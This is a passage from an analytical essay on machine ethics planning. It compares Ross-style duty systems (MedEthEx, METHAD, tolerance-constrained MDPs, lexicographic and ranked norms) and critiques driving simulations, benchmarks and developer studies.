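Hooker and Kim's point about disagreement is stronger. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. An automated car that hands control back to the driver has made a decision that may hurt somebody. The restriction is useful advice about which machines to build, but it doesn't settle what a machine should do once it faces a disputed case.

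Hooker and Kim propose to derive rules from the idea that people act for reasons. The first rule is that a person who acts for certain reasons must be able to suppose, consistently, that everyone with those reasons acts the same way. Someone who steals a watch because it is easy fails this test, since if everyone did so, shops would lock up their watches and stealing them would no longer be easy. A second rule forbids interfering with other people's coherent plans without their informed consent. Among the actions that pass both tests, the agent should choose one that it can rationally believe produces the most good.

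They apply this to a patient who refuses a medicine that would only make him a little more comfortable. Anderson and Anderson hold that a machine should not notify an overseer, because that would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree. The patient may prefer that nobody finds out, but that preference is not a plan, so notifying the overseer doesn't interfere with any plan of his. It also has a greater expected benefit. They would require consent only if notification had further effects, such as the loss of privileges that the patient planned to use.

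Hooker and Kim's method doesn't use ethicists' verdicts, but it still depends on contestable judgement. They don't analyse what counts as interference, and they leave programmers to identify the reasons for an action and decide what it is rational to believe. Many people would say that a patient is entitled to some control over who hears about his medical decisions. If that reaction counts against Hooker and Kim's definition of autonomy, intuitions about cases still have a role.

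### Whether duties can be added up

Hooker and Kim also object to the way GenEth and its predecessors score autonomy. They consider a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, they argue, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the total. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough, even though the wrong done to the manager is the same.

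The objection assumes that the program adds up the scores, but the learned clauses don't. The MedEthEx clause that protects a fully autonomous refusal sets no bound on beneficence, so no amount of benefit can override the refusal. The objection is stronger against a planner that adds up penalties. If the designer assigns a penalty for each person whom the machine fails to benefit, enough small penalties will add up to more than any fixed penalty for imprisoning someone.

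Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, make the same assumption about EthEl, the Andersons' medication-reminder system. They say it adds an action's scores for the three medical duties and picks the action with the higher total. In the antibiotic case from MedEthEx, the scores add up to −2 for accepting the refusal and 3 for trying again, so addition would have the health worker challenge the refusal, contrary to the learned clauses.

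Their own proposal doesn't depend on this mistake. They argue that humans have a single overriding duty, to bring about enough expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties. In their view, an action is good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy, even if another action would produce more happiness. They imagine a machine called HedonMed that would calculate the effects of its actions on everyone and fall back on familiar moral rules when it lacked time or information.

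HedonMed would treat autonomy as an important part of a person's welfare, but could override even a fully autonomous refusal in rare cases. It would also count effects on other people. In Lucas and Comstock's example, a medicine would relieve one patient's tolerable pain, but another patient needs it to survive. HedonMed would give it to the second patient. MedEthEx ignores other people, but a designer can correct this within Ross's theory by adding duties to them.

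Ross's example of the promise is still a problem for HedonMed. A machine that only has to do enough good isn't required to break the promise for one extra unit of good, which is an improvement on Moore. But if keeping the promise and breaking it would both do enough good, the machine may do either, whereas on Ross's view it should keep the promise.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the theoretical one, because Lucas and Comstock accept that HedonMed needs technology that did not exist when they wrote, and that an artificial agent should follow Ross's duties at first. They expect the agent to depart from those duties only as it gathers more information.

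### Learning numerical weights: METHAD

Another way to learn from cases is to keep numerical weights but combine them in a more complicated way than addition. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) does this with METHAD, a program that advises on whether to carry out a medical treatment. METHAD uses the same three duties as MedEthEx, leaving out justice because countries and theorists disagree about how to distribute medical resources.

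Meier and colleagues object that the rules in MedEthEx are too clear-cut for clinical ethics, and that a set of rules covering every relevant factor would become long and convoluted. Their system, METHAD, instead uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections whose nodes stand for concepts such as "quality of life" or "autonomy". The user enters up to twenty facts about a case, including the likely effects of treatment and the patient's capacity to decide.

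At each step, every node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by its connection weight, and an S-shaped function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle. The output ranges from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour), and 0.5 or above counts as approval.

A genetic algorithm learns the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the correct answers, and combines and alters them to produce the next sets. The answers came from published collections of clinical cases or, where those gave none, from the team's ethicists, who judged what an ethics committee would probably decide.

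Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two-thirds of their 69 cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with three different divisions. Agreement averaged 92% on the training cases and 75% on the test cases. These figures separate old cases from new ones, which GenEth's 88% does not, so the 75% is the figure to compare with other systems' performance on unfamiliar dilemmas. Test agreement ranged from 92% for patients' refusals of treatment to 60% for futile treatment, apart from 27% for mental health, which had only three cases.

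For competent patients who refuse highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions, METHAD's outputs were initially 0.3 to 0.6 too favourable to treatment. In many training cases, a large benefit with few side effects had been a good reason to treat, and METHAD had not learned that a competent refusal could override it. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy was decisive. The antibiotic case causes the same difficulty for fixed weights in MedEthEx. METHAD's S-shaped functions make it more flexible than a weighted sum, but it still needed examples of the exception.

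METHAD outputs a number, which is closer to what a planner needs than a set of clauses. A designer could run the program on every state and treatment decision before planning begins and convert the results into penalties. The moral constraint would remain linear, however complicated METHAD's calculation. But METHAD learned to match recommendations on single cases, and nothing in its training shows that one treatment decision with an error of 0.6 is as bad as two with errors of 0.3.

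## Setting the tolerance

Suppose a hospital robot has promised a nurse a delivery by noon, and a patient on crutches is blocking the corridor. If the robot waits, it breaks its promise, with a penalty of 3. If it squeezes past, it jostles the patient, with a penalty of 5, but it arrives sooner. If these penalties reflect the stringency of the two duties, Ross would say the robot should wait. A planner with a tolerance of 6 can choose either act, so it picks squeezing past, which has the higher task reward. With a tolerance of 2, the planner can choose neither act and returns no policy, although Ross would still say that waiting is right.

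Ross compares the available acts with each other, but a tolerance limit only separates policies that meet a fixed number from those that don't, ignoring differences within each group. A tolerance between 3 and 5 doesn't solve the problem either. At 4, for example, the robot may squeeze past half the time, because its average penalty is then 4. Only a tolerance of exactly 3 makes it wait every time, and that number is specific to this corridor and these two duties.

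### Measuring from the lowest possible penalty

A designer can find the right number for each problem by solving two linear programs. The first ignores the task and finds the lowest expected cumulative penalty that any policy can achieve, J_min. The second maximises task value over the policies that satisfy

J ≤ J_min + σ

where σ is a slack that the designer chooses. In the corridor, J_min is 3. With no slack the robot waits, with a slack of 1 it may squeeze past half the time, and with a slack of 2 it may always do so.

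With zero slack, duty comes strictly before the task, because the reward decides only between policies that tie for the lowest penalty. This ordering is called lexicographic. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, added slack to MDPs with ranked objectives and tested their model on semi-autonomous driving. The slack lets a planner accept a small loss on one objective to improve the objectives ranked below it. Their model also lets the order of the objectives depend on the state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the rule for any number of objectives, which is to keep the policies within the slack of the best on the first objective, then apply the same test to the remaining policies on the second, and so on.

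*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines ranking with capping. Objectives are ranked, but improving a higher objective stops mattering once that objective reaches a threshold. Applied to duties, the planner meets the tolerance if it can and otherwise gets as close as possible. The table compares the rules in the corridor and on the single road from the earlier example, where high speed saves 4 minutes and incurs a penalty of 4.

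| Rule | Largest J allowed in the corridor | Largest J allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance of 2 | no policy qualifies | 2 |
| Tolerance of 2, or J_min if that is higher | 3 | 2 |
| J_min plus a slack of 2 | 5 | 2 |
| J_min with no slack | 3 | 0 |

The last rule is the closest to Ross, since it always picks the policy with the least neglect. It also forbids speeding on the road, where no duty opposes careful driving and speeding would only save the commuter time. The other three rules allow the car to speed on half its trips.

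But zero slack also has a drawback. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that a lexicographic objective ranks even the tiniest gain on the first priority above a large gain on the second. A library robot with no slack would make an hour's detour to avoid a 0.1% chance of a penalty of 4, an expected penalty of 0.004. This seems absurd mainly because someone is probably waiting for the robot. If so, the delay neglects a duty, and the designer should have penalized the delay. Zero slack therefore works well only if the list of duties includes everything that could justify neglecting one of them. A small slack partly makes up for omissions, but it should be well below the smallest difference in penalty that matters morally. In the corridor that difference is 2, and even a slack of 0.5 lets the robot squeeze past a quarter of the time.

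Measuring the tolerance from J_min also removes the warning that developers get when no policy meets a fixed tolerance. The planner always returns a policy, even if the lowest possible penalty is 50. Developers can keep the warning by setting a separate ceiling on J_min and refusing to deploy the machine if J_min exceeds it.

### Choosing the number

A fixed tolerance matters only between J_min and the expected penalty of the optimal amoral policy. No policy satisfies a lower tolerance, and raising the tolerance beyond this range changes nothing. On the single road, the range is from 0 to 4.

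Ross's theory gives no basis for choosing a particular number within the range. Svegliato and colleagues try tolerances of 3, 6 and 9 in their driving simulations but don't derive them from anything. They describe the penalties for the two duties only as low and high, so readers can't tell how many neglected duties a tolerance of 6 allows.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discuss a similar problem with rules such as "reach the goal safely with probability at least 0.5". They admit that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a wider argument about what risk is acceptable for the system's intended use. A designer could set a tolerance for careless driving in a similar way, by measuring how often good human drivers are careless on the same roads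 and requiring the car to do better. This would be much harder for gratitude or reparation, because nobody records how often people neglect those duties.

It also helps to calculate how many violations a tolerance allows across all the machines that use it. A tolerance of 1 on the single road allows speeding on a quarter of trips. If 10,000 cars each make 500 such trips a year, 1.25 million of those trips can involve speeding. People who would accept speeding on a quarter of trips might well object to that total.

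The length of the planning problem also matters. If a trip has four such roads and the tolerance for the whole trip is 1, the car speeds on average on one road in sixteen. If the designer treats each road as a separate trip with its own tolerance of 1, the car speeds on one road in four.

### One limit or several

A shared tolerance of 6 allows both a policy with expected penalties of 3 for fidelity and 3 for non-maleficence and a policy with penalties of 0 and 6. A designer who finds the second unacceptable could give each duty its own limit by treating each limit as a separate moral principle and requiring a policy to satisfy all of them. Svegliato and colleagues suggest combining principles in this way to handle disagreements between stakeholders.

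Separate limits save the designer from having to compare duties. Multiplying both the fidelity penalties and the fidelity limit by ten doesn't change what the machine may do, so the duties don't need a common scale. But Ross's theory requires such comparisons, and leaving them out can produce bad results.

In the corridor, suppose the limit is 2 for each duty and the robot waits with probability p. Its expected penalty is 3p for fidelity and 5(1 − p) for non-maleficence. The fidelity limit requires p to be at most 2/3, and the non-maleficence limit requires it to be at least 0.6. The robot must therefore jostle the patient at least a third of the time, even though waiting has the lower penalty, because always waiting would exceed the fidelity limit. If the limit is 1 for each duty, no policy satisfies both limits.

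A shared tolerance of 4 allows the robot to wait every time but doesn't require it to. Combining a shared tolerance with a tighter limit on the gravest duty is probably better than using either alone. With a shared tolerance of 4 and a limit of 0.5 on non-maleficence, the robot may squeeze past at most 10% of the time.

### Average penalties and single runs

The tolerance limits the average penalty, so a 1% chance of a penalty of 100 counts the same as a certain penalty of 1. For example, a serious injury on one delivery in a hundred might count the same as a moment's annoyance on every delivery. If the designer thinks the injury is more than 100 times as bad as the annoyance, its penalty should be higher. But changing the penalties won't make a limit on the average hold on each run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a policy that stays within its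 budget on average has a 25% chance of using twice that budget.

The alternative of requiring every possible run to stay within the limit ignores how likely each run is. In the earlier library example, the short path always incurs a penalty of 4, while the long path has two separate 10% chances of that penalty. The long path's worst run has a penalty of 8 and a probability of 1%. A limit of 5 on every run therefore rejects the long path and accepts the short one, although the long path's average penalty is only 0.8.

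A third option is to limit the probability that a run goes over budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that once a run has exceeded the budget, further violations don't affect this constraint, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid them. For duties, an average limit is usually the best starting point because it counts every neglect in proportion to its probability. The designer can then add a limit that applies to every run for a few outcomes that the machine can avoid.

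### Policies that choose at random

With a tolerance of 3 on the single road, the car speeds on three-quarters of trips under the best policy. The expected penalty is exactly 3 and the average trip takes 7 minutes. Svegliato and colleagues give two ways to turn occupancies into a policy. The first gives each action a probability in proportion to its occupancy, which keeps the expected penalty at 3. The second always takes the action with the largest occupancy, which here is high speed, so the car speeds on every trip and its penalty of 4 exceeds the limit. With a tolerance of 1, the car never speeds under the second method and takes 10 minutes, although the limit would allow an average of 9.

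With a single tolerance, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. The linear program has one balance equation for each state and one constraint for the tolerance, so a solution at a corner has at most one more nonzero unknown than there are states. Every state that the policy reaches needs at least one action with a nonzero occupancy, which leaves at most one extra action. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same kind of count for a related problem about financial risk. Each further limit allows one more extra action, so seven separate limits for Ross's seven duties could require random choices in up to seven states.

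This suggests a way to remove the randomness without breaking the limit. In the one state where the policy randomises, the planner can fix each of the two actions in turn and calculate J for both resulting policies. The random policy's J lies between these two values, so at least one of the new policies is within the tolerance. In the road example, this gives normal speed. The result may not be the best policy without randomness, which generally takes a harder search to find.

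A machine can also make a single random choice before it starts. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a theorem that a problem with W constraints and a guaranteed end can be solved optimally by picking at random among W + 1 policies that never randomise, each of which differs from the next in one state. In the first hospital example, the robot drove fast with probability 4/9 whenever it was free. It gets the same average reward and penalty by tossing a fair coin once and then driving either always fast or always carefully. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* notes that a policy like the 4/9 one may have to randomise infinitely often, and describes policies that make no more random choices in any run than there are constraints.

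Neither version removes the moral objection to random policies. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, exclude such policies partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Ross gives a reason to agree, because if two trips are alike in every morally relevant way, speeding can't be right on one and wrong on the other. A driver whose duties are exactly balanced may speed or not, but the car randomises only because it has some allowance left. If the car injures a pedestrian on a fast trip, the manufacturer could explain why the average was acceptable but not why the car was speeding on that trip.

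Setting the slack to zero avoids the difficulty. For each state, a planner can find the actions that minimize the expected future penalty, delete the others, and solve the ordinary MDP that remains, which never requires a random choice.

### Replanning with a fresh tolerance

Many machines replan whenever their circumstances change. If the planner starts with the full tolerance each time, each new plan allows as much neglect of duty as the first. Suppose a trip has four roads, each shorter than the last, with a penalty of 4 for speeding on any of them and a tolerance of 4. A single plan for the whole trip has the car speed on the first road, where it saves the most time, and obey the limit on the other three. If the car replans before each road with a fresh tolerance of 4, it speeds on all four roads, and its total penalty is 16, which exceeds the tolerance even though each plan stays within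 it.

The remedy is to carry forward only what is left. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, subtract the expected cost of each step from the remaining limit and divide the result by the discount factor:

new limit = (old limit − cost of the step) / γ

The division by γ is necessary because the first step of the new plan isn't discounted. With γ = 0.9, a limit of 4 and a penalty of 1, the new limit is (4 − 1) / 0.9, or about 3.33. In the four-road example without discounting, speeding on the first road reduces the limit to 0, so the car can't speed again.

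Refusing to replan also has a problem, because a plan that meets its limit at the start can later require an action that is known to exceed it. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a rover choosing between two tunnels, with a limit of 5 on expected damage. Tunnel A is more rewarding but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would cause 10 units of wheel damage. Tunnel B is certain to be clear. If the rover's sensor, which is right 80% of the time, indicates rocks in tunnel A, the expected damage there rises to 8. The optimal plan still sends the rover in, because it averages this case with the one where the sensor finds no rocks and the expected damage is only 2. If the rover replanned after the sensor reading with the same limit of 5, it would take tunnel B.

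Rare situations make this worse. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) describes someone who wants to limit the risk of going broke before retirement and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because winning is so unlikely that whatever happens afterwards hardly affects the average. Similarly, a hospital robot with a tolerance of 1 could do something with a penalty of 100 in any situation that it has a 1% chance of meeting. A limit on the average doesn't distinguish between a 1% chance of an accident and a 1% chance of a situation in which the robot chooses to neglect a duty. The difference is crucial for Ross, because duty proper depends on the circumstances the agent is in, however unlikely they were.

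A planner with an average limit does not need to track past neglect. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) relies on a standard theorem that, under such limits, policies based only on the current state do as well as policies that use the whole history. Ho and colleagues do use the history, because they apply the remaining limit at every later stage. They prove that if any policy meets these stricter limits, there is an optimal one that never randomises. On the single road with a tolerance of 3, the car would never speed, because choosing high speed would immediately take its total to 4. In Ho and colleagues' tests, policies that met the stricter limits earned rewards competitive with those of ordinary constrained planning.

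However, if some penalties are unavoidable, there may be no policy that meets the limit at every stage. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of meeting an emergency in which every action has a penalty of 20. Its expected penalty at the start is 2, which is within a tolerance of 5, but if the emergency happens, every action exceeds the limit. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should apply only to the consequences of decisions, not to events outside the agent's control.

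Measuring slack from the lowest achievable penalty in each state would follow that advice. In the emergency, where that penalty is 20, the robot's limit would be 20 plus the slack. With zero slack, replanning changes nothing as long as the model stays the same, because the lowest future penalty depends only on the current state. Positive slack can accumulate if it is allowed at every step. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action within a small slack of the best at each step. If each of sixty steps allows an extra penalty of 0.1, the total can be as much as 6 above the minimum. To keep the total slack to 1, a designer has to allow about 0.017 per step.

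### Ranking instead of capping

Several systems rank moral requirements without using a tolerance. An early example for learning agents is norm-guided reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards and punishments. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a logic program to check each action against a set of norms, and the agent receives a fixed punishment for every action that violates them. The agent learns to predict future punishments separately from future task rewards. Among the actions with the least expected punishment, it takes the one with the highest expected task reward, which is equivalent to setting the tolerance to zero.

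The size of the punishment doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles every policy's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. Neufeld also reports a proof that subtracting the punishments from the reward gives the same result if their weight is high enough. On the single road, any weight above 1 stops the car from speeding. So a designer who wants zero slack doesn't need a separate constraint, though one is useful for allowing a specific amount of neglect.

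In a small version of the video game Pac-Man, where a norm forbade eating ghosts, this training cut the number of ghosts eaten from 0.851 to 0.142 per game. Adding a supervisor that blocked forbidden moves during play reduced it to 0.001.

A fixed punishment for any violation can't represent stringency. In the corridor, waiting and squeezing past would receive the same punishment unless the designer ranked one norm above the other. With a ranking, obeying the stronger norm would count as full compliance, and violating the weaker one would go unpunished. Neufeld thinks this is right for a parent who speeds to save a dying child, but suggests that a lesser punishment may be appropriate when the agent's own actions caused the conflict. The method also has trouble with duties that arise from violations. Suppose a robot must deliver on time or, failing that, warn the nurse. If it is late, it receives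 the same punishment whether or not it warns her, so it has no moral incentive to do what Ross would require after a broken promise.

Kolker and colleagues rank whole moral theories and allow ties. Their planner checks each possible outcome of a policy in hindsight. An outcome draws an objection if it violates a theory, another policy could have led to an outcome without that violation, and that policy was less likely beforehand to violate the theory. A higher-ranked theory can block the objection. The planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that draw objections, counting an outcome once for each objection, and picks the policy with the lowest total. It can therefore recommend the least objectionable policy in a dilemma where a fixed tolerance would rule out every policy.

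The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If the planner ranks Hal's welfare and Carla's equally, Hal takes the insulin, with an objection score of 0.109. If Carla's welfare comes first, he stays at home, because any risk to her rules out taking it. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing to the first case raises the score to 0.237, but Hal still takes the insulin. This roughly matches Ross's claim that an outweighed duty still counts.

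The planner limits the task's expected cost and looks for the least objectionable policy within that limit. This reverses the order in Svegliato and colleagues' method, and it can force a machine to neglect a duty. On the single road, driving at normal speed exceeds a limit of 9 minutes, and since Kolker and colleagues don't allow random policies, the car has to speed on every trip. Their planner solved the insulin problem, which has 286 combinations of state and time, in less than a tenth of a second. But they expect its running time to grow exponentially and recommend it only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

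*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 98 dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from a larger group of people towards a smaller one. It ranks norms strictly and converts the ranking into weights, each large enough that a 1% improvement on one norm outweighs perfect compliance with every norm below it. Two norms get weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm ranked above them would get 20,200. With Ross's seven duties, the top weight would be about 2.1 trillion.

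The weights give every policy a single score, so different algorithms are easy to compare. An agent trained with the moral costs subtracted from its reward scored best in all 14 combinations of scenario and ranking that Rosen and colleagues report. In one scenario that involved self-sacrifice, this agent scored 0.996, a random agent scored 0.955, and two algorithms that cap the expected moral cost scored 0.849 and 0.625. This result gives reason for caution about learning under a cap, but it is only weak evidence against caps in planning, because the learning algorithms approximate the constrained problem, whereas a linear program solves it exactly.

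The benchmark's training penalties have the same flaw as a limit on the probability of going over budget. They penalize an agent for breaking a rule such as "do not push anyone" only the first time in each episode, so a second push adds nothing to that rule's penalty, though further harm can still count under other norms. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent tragic dilemmas, in which conflicting norms have equal force.

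A strict ranking fits Ross poorly even when the norms are unequal, because he gave no duty permanent priority over the others. If non-maleficence ranks above fidelity, a policy that is 1% less likely to jostle a patient scores higher even if it breaks every promise the robot has made. Penalties of 5 for jostling a patient and 3 for breaking a promise at least allow two broken promises to outweigh one jostled patient.

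## Testing the policy: driving simulations and a developer study

Svegliato and colleagues tested their planner by using it to plan trips for a simulated car under several ethical settings, and by asking planning experts to write such settings.

### The simulated city

The simulations use the city described earlier, with speed limits of 25 mph on city streets, 45 mph on county roads and 75 mph on highways. Pedestrian traffic on each road is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. Low speed is 10 mph below the limit and high speed is 10 mph above it. The planner minimises travel time, which includes 5 seconds for each turn and 2 seconds for every 10 mph of acceleration.

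The car still has two duties. It neglects smooth operation when it drives at low speed in light traffic. It neglects careful operation when it drives at high speed, or at normal speed in heavy traffic.

Svegliato and colleagues planned three trips, or tasks, and calculated the price of morality as a percentage of the optimal amoral policy's value. The table gives their figures for the duties and for two absolute rules tested under divine command theory.

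| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties, τ = 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, τ = 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, τ = 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Never above the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Never above the limit, nor at it in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |

On a trip that takes the amoral car half an hour, 16.07% is nearly five extra minutes and 7.91% is a little over two.

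The last row also gives the added driving time at zero tolerance, because a car that may neglect neither duty has to drive at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, exactly as it does under the stricter rule. Raising the tolerance from zero cuts the added time on task 1 by 5.06 percentage points for the first three units, 4.11 for the next three and 4.05 for the last three. The savings also shrink on the other two tasks, as expected if the planner uses the tolerance first where it saves the most time.

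A tolerance of 9 removes about two-thirds of the performance loss from full compliance on tasks 1 and 2, but only a third on task 3, probably because task 3 is a longer trip. The tolerance applies to the whole trip, so it covers a smaller share of the driving on a longer one.

The choice of ethical theory can affect the price much more than the tolerance does. Under virtue ethics, with an exemplar who avoids highways and places full of students, the price on task 2 was 94.43%.

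### Where the car used its tolerance

Svegliato and colleagues describe one trip with τ = 9 in detail. The car takes Gray Street, Service Road and Sunrise Highway to the office, the same route as the amoral car. It neglects no duties on Service Road or Sunrise Highway. It uses all its tolerance on Gray Street, where it drives at the speed limit in heavy traffic and sometimes exceeds it in light traffic. Light traffic on Gray Street is the only state in which the car chooses at random, and a single tolerance never requires more than one such state.

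They attribute the neglect to the tolerance but don't say why it all happens on the first road. The speeds suggest a reason. For each type of road, this table gives the seconds of cruising time that the car saves per mile by neglecting careful operation:

| Road | At the limit instead of below it, heavy traffic | Above the limit instead of at it, light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| City street | 96 | 41 |
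| County road | 23 | 15 |
| Highway | 7 | 6 |

If Gray Street is a city street, as its name suggests, neglecting careful operation saves far more time there than on a highway of similar length. The planner therefore neglects it where doing so saves the most time.

The penalties don't show whether that is also the least harmful place. They vary with pedestrian traffic but apparently not with the type of road, so driving past a crowd at 25 mph incurs the same penalty as driving past one at 75 mph. The model also gives highways the same 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic as city streets, which is hard to believe.

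The simulations are good evidence that the solver meets its specification but weak evidence that the car would behave well, because Svegliato and colleagues tested each policy in the same model that produced it. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed and colleagues point out that most policies are optimal and obey their constraints within their own model. Faults in the model are nearly impossible to find until a machine acts in the real world, and in 2023 Nashed and colleagues knew of no ethical decision-making system in real use. Svegliato and colleagues themselves judged the car's behaviour appropriate for each ethical framework, without asking an ethicist or anyone who might be a passenger or pedestrian.

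### The developer study

Seven experts in planning and robotics took part in the second test. They had experience with MDPs but not with ethics. Svegliato and colleagues gave them a finished model for driving from any location in the city to the office, and asked them to enforce two requirements:

- The car should drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation.
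- It should never drive at high speed in heavy traffic.

Each expert did this twice, in random order, once by editing the reward function and once by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance. Svegliato and colleagues then simulated the resulting policies ten times from each location and averaged the number of violations.

All the duty-based policies completed the trip optimally and met the requirements, with exactly one violation. Most of the policies based on edited rewards were faulty. Some were faster but had more than one violation, and others had fewer than one but were slower than necessary. Specifying duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for editing rewards.

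The result is exactly one violation, although the first requirement would have allowed fewer, because a planner that minimises travel time uses the whole limit. On some routes, the best way to do this is to break the rule on a single road whatever the traffic, since the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 add up to 1. The car then commits a violation on every trip. This satisfies the requirement as written, but a person who asks for "at most once" may well be hoping for none.

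The second requirement is hard to express with penalties, because even a very large penalty still allows an occasional fast drive past a crowd. In practice a large penalty usually works, because the planner can save more time by using its tolerance elsewhere. A developer who wants to rule this out entirely should forbid the state with a separate constraint.

The difference in quality is more convincing than the difference in time. With seven participants, one person who spent two and a half hours longer on the reward task would account for the whole 21-minute gap in average time, and Svegliato and colleagues report only the averages. Seven people also can't be split evenly between the two possible orders, so practice may have helped one method slightly more than the other.

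The task also favoured duties because it set a limit on the expected number of violations, which is exactly what a tolerance expresses. An edited reward sets one exchange rate between time and violations for the whole city, and a rate that produces one violation on a short trip may produce three on a long one. The study is therefore good evidence that developers can write this kind of requirement more easily as a constraint. But Svegliato and colleagues had turned the moral question into a count of violations before the experts began. If they had asked for a car that treats pedestrians considerately, the experts would have had to decide what counts as neglect and how bad each kind is. The study didn't test whether the method helps with those decisions.

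### Later tests

The 2021 paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at AAAI, a leading AI conference, according to UMass Amherst, where its authors worked. Nobody seems to have repeated either of its experiments. The closest to a replication is Stojanovski and colleagues' test in the same city, but their planner has no tolerance. The 2020 library robot was a single demonstration, and the later experiment with merging cars did not use duties.

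Other researchers have tested a related method. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) adds penalties to a logic-based planner so that it can choose the least serious violation when it can't avoid them all. In two test domains, the new planner found better plans than its predecessor and prevented harm to humans, which its predecessor did not consider. The paper lists refining the penalties with ethics experts as a next step.

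The driving simulations don't include promises, but a recent experiment includes something similar. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) compare five designs for a rescue vehicle in *Moral Rebel Agents*. A user assigns the vehicle one victim, and it may come across others on the way. Every victim has a deadline, and entering a hazardous area violates a norm.

In the main example, the vehicle is on its way to John when it detects Sheila. Two of the designs are meant to improve the overall rescue outcome, one of them while avoiding hazards. Both turn aside for Sheila and miss John's deadline, apparently because their rule scores the situation just after Sheila's pickup, when the loss of John is still to come. The "dutiful" design turns aside only if it can still reach John in time. It collects John first and then picks up a third victim, Max. In the experiments, this design completed most of its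 assigned rescues and still made additional ones while respecting the norm.

The dutiful vehicle comes closer to Ross's duty of fidelity than the self-driving car does, but it makes the commitment too strong. It would not abandon John even to save two other people, whereas Ross thought a large enough gain could outweigh a promise.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports interviews with outside academic experts about whether a care robot's ethical rules were understandable, complete, correct and in line with the relevant values. It also describes a proof of concept built on a real robot. This goes further than the 2021 study, although someone can agree with a rule without approving of everything a robot does under it.

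### A checklist for judging an ethical planner

Very different policies can have expected penalties within the tolerance. Suppose a trip covers five city streets, each a mile long. The two kinds of violation that the developer study allows each have a penalty of 1, and the tolerance is 1. Policy A breaks the rule on the first street whatever the traffic, then drives carefully. Policy B never exceeds the speed limit, but drives at the limit through heavy traffic on all five streets.

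| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations in light traffic | 0.8 | 0 |
| Expected violations in heavy traffic | 0.2 | 1 |
| Expected total penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Average cruising time saved | 52 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Most violations on one trip | 1 | 5 |
| Expected total penalty if heavy traffic is twice as common | 1 | 2 |

Both policies stay within the tolerance limit, and the planner selects B because it saves more time. Four checks would help someone decide whether to accept B.

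1. **Add up the penalty for each duty separately.** The planner's occupancies already contain the necessary information. The benchmark by Rosen and colleagues likewise scores each norm on its own before combining the scores. In this example, both policies neglect only careful operation, so the evaluator also has to separate light traffic from heavy traffic to see the difference.

2. **Find the worst single run and how likely it is.** For a task that ends, the evaluator can replace the average over next states in the recursion for J with the largest value among the states that could come next. Simulations can easily miss a rare run. Policy B commits five violations on about one trip in 3,125, so 100 simulated trips, the default number in Rosen and colleagues' benchmark, would miss this case 97% of the time.

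3. **Change each penalty and plan again.** Suppose the designer gradually raises the penalty for driving at the limit in heavy traffic. At first the planner goes on using all its tolerance in heavy traffic. Once the penalty passes 7/3, the ratio of the times saved in the two kinds of traffic, the planner switches to speeding in light traffic and is careful around crowds. A penalty of 2.3 and one of 2.4 thus give opposite policies.

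4. **Compare the policy with verdicts on new cases.** The people judging should not have seen the planner's answers, and the designer should not have used the cases to set the penalties.

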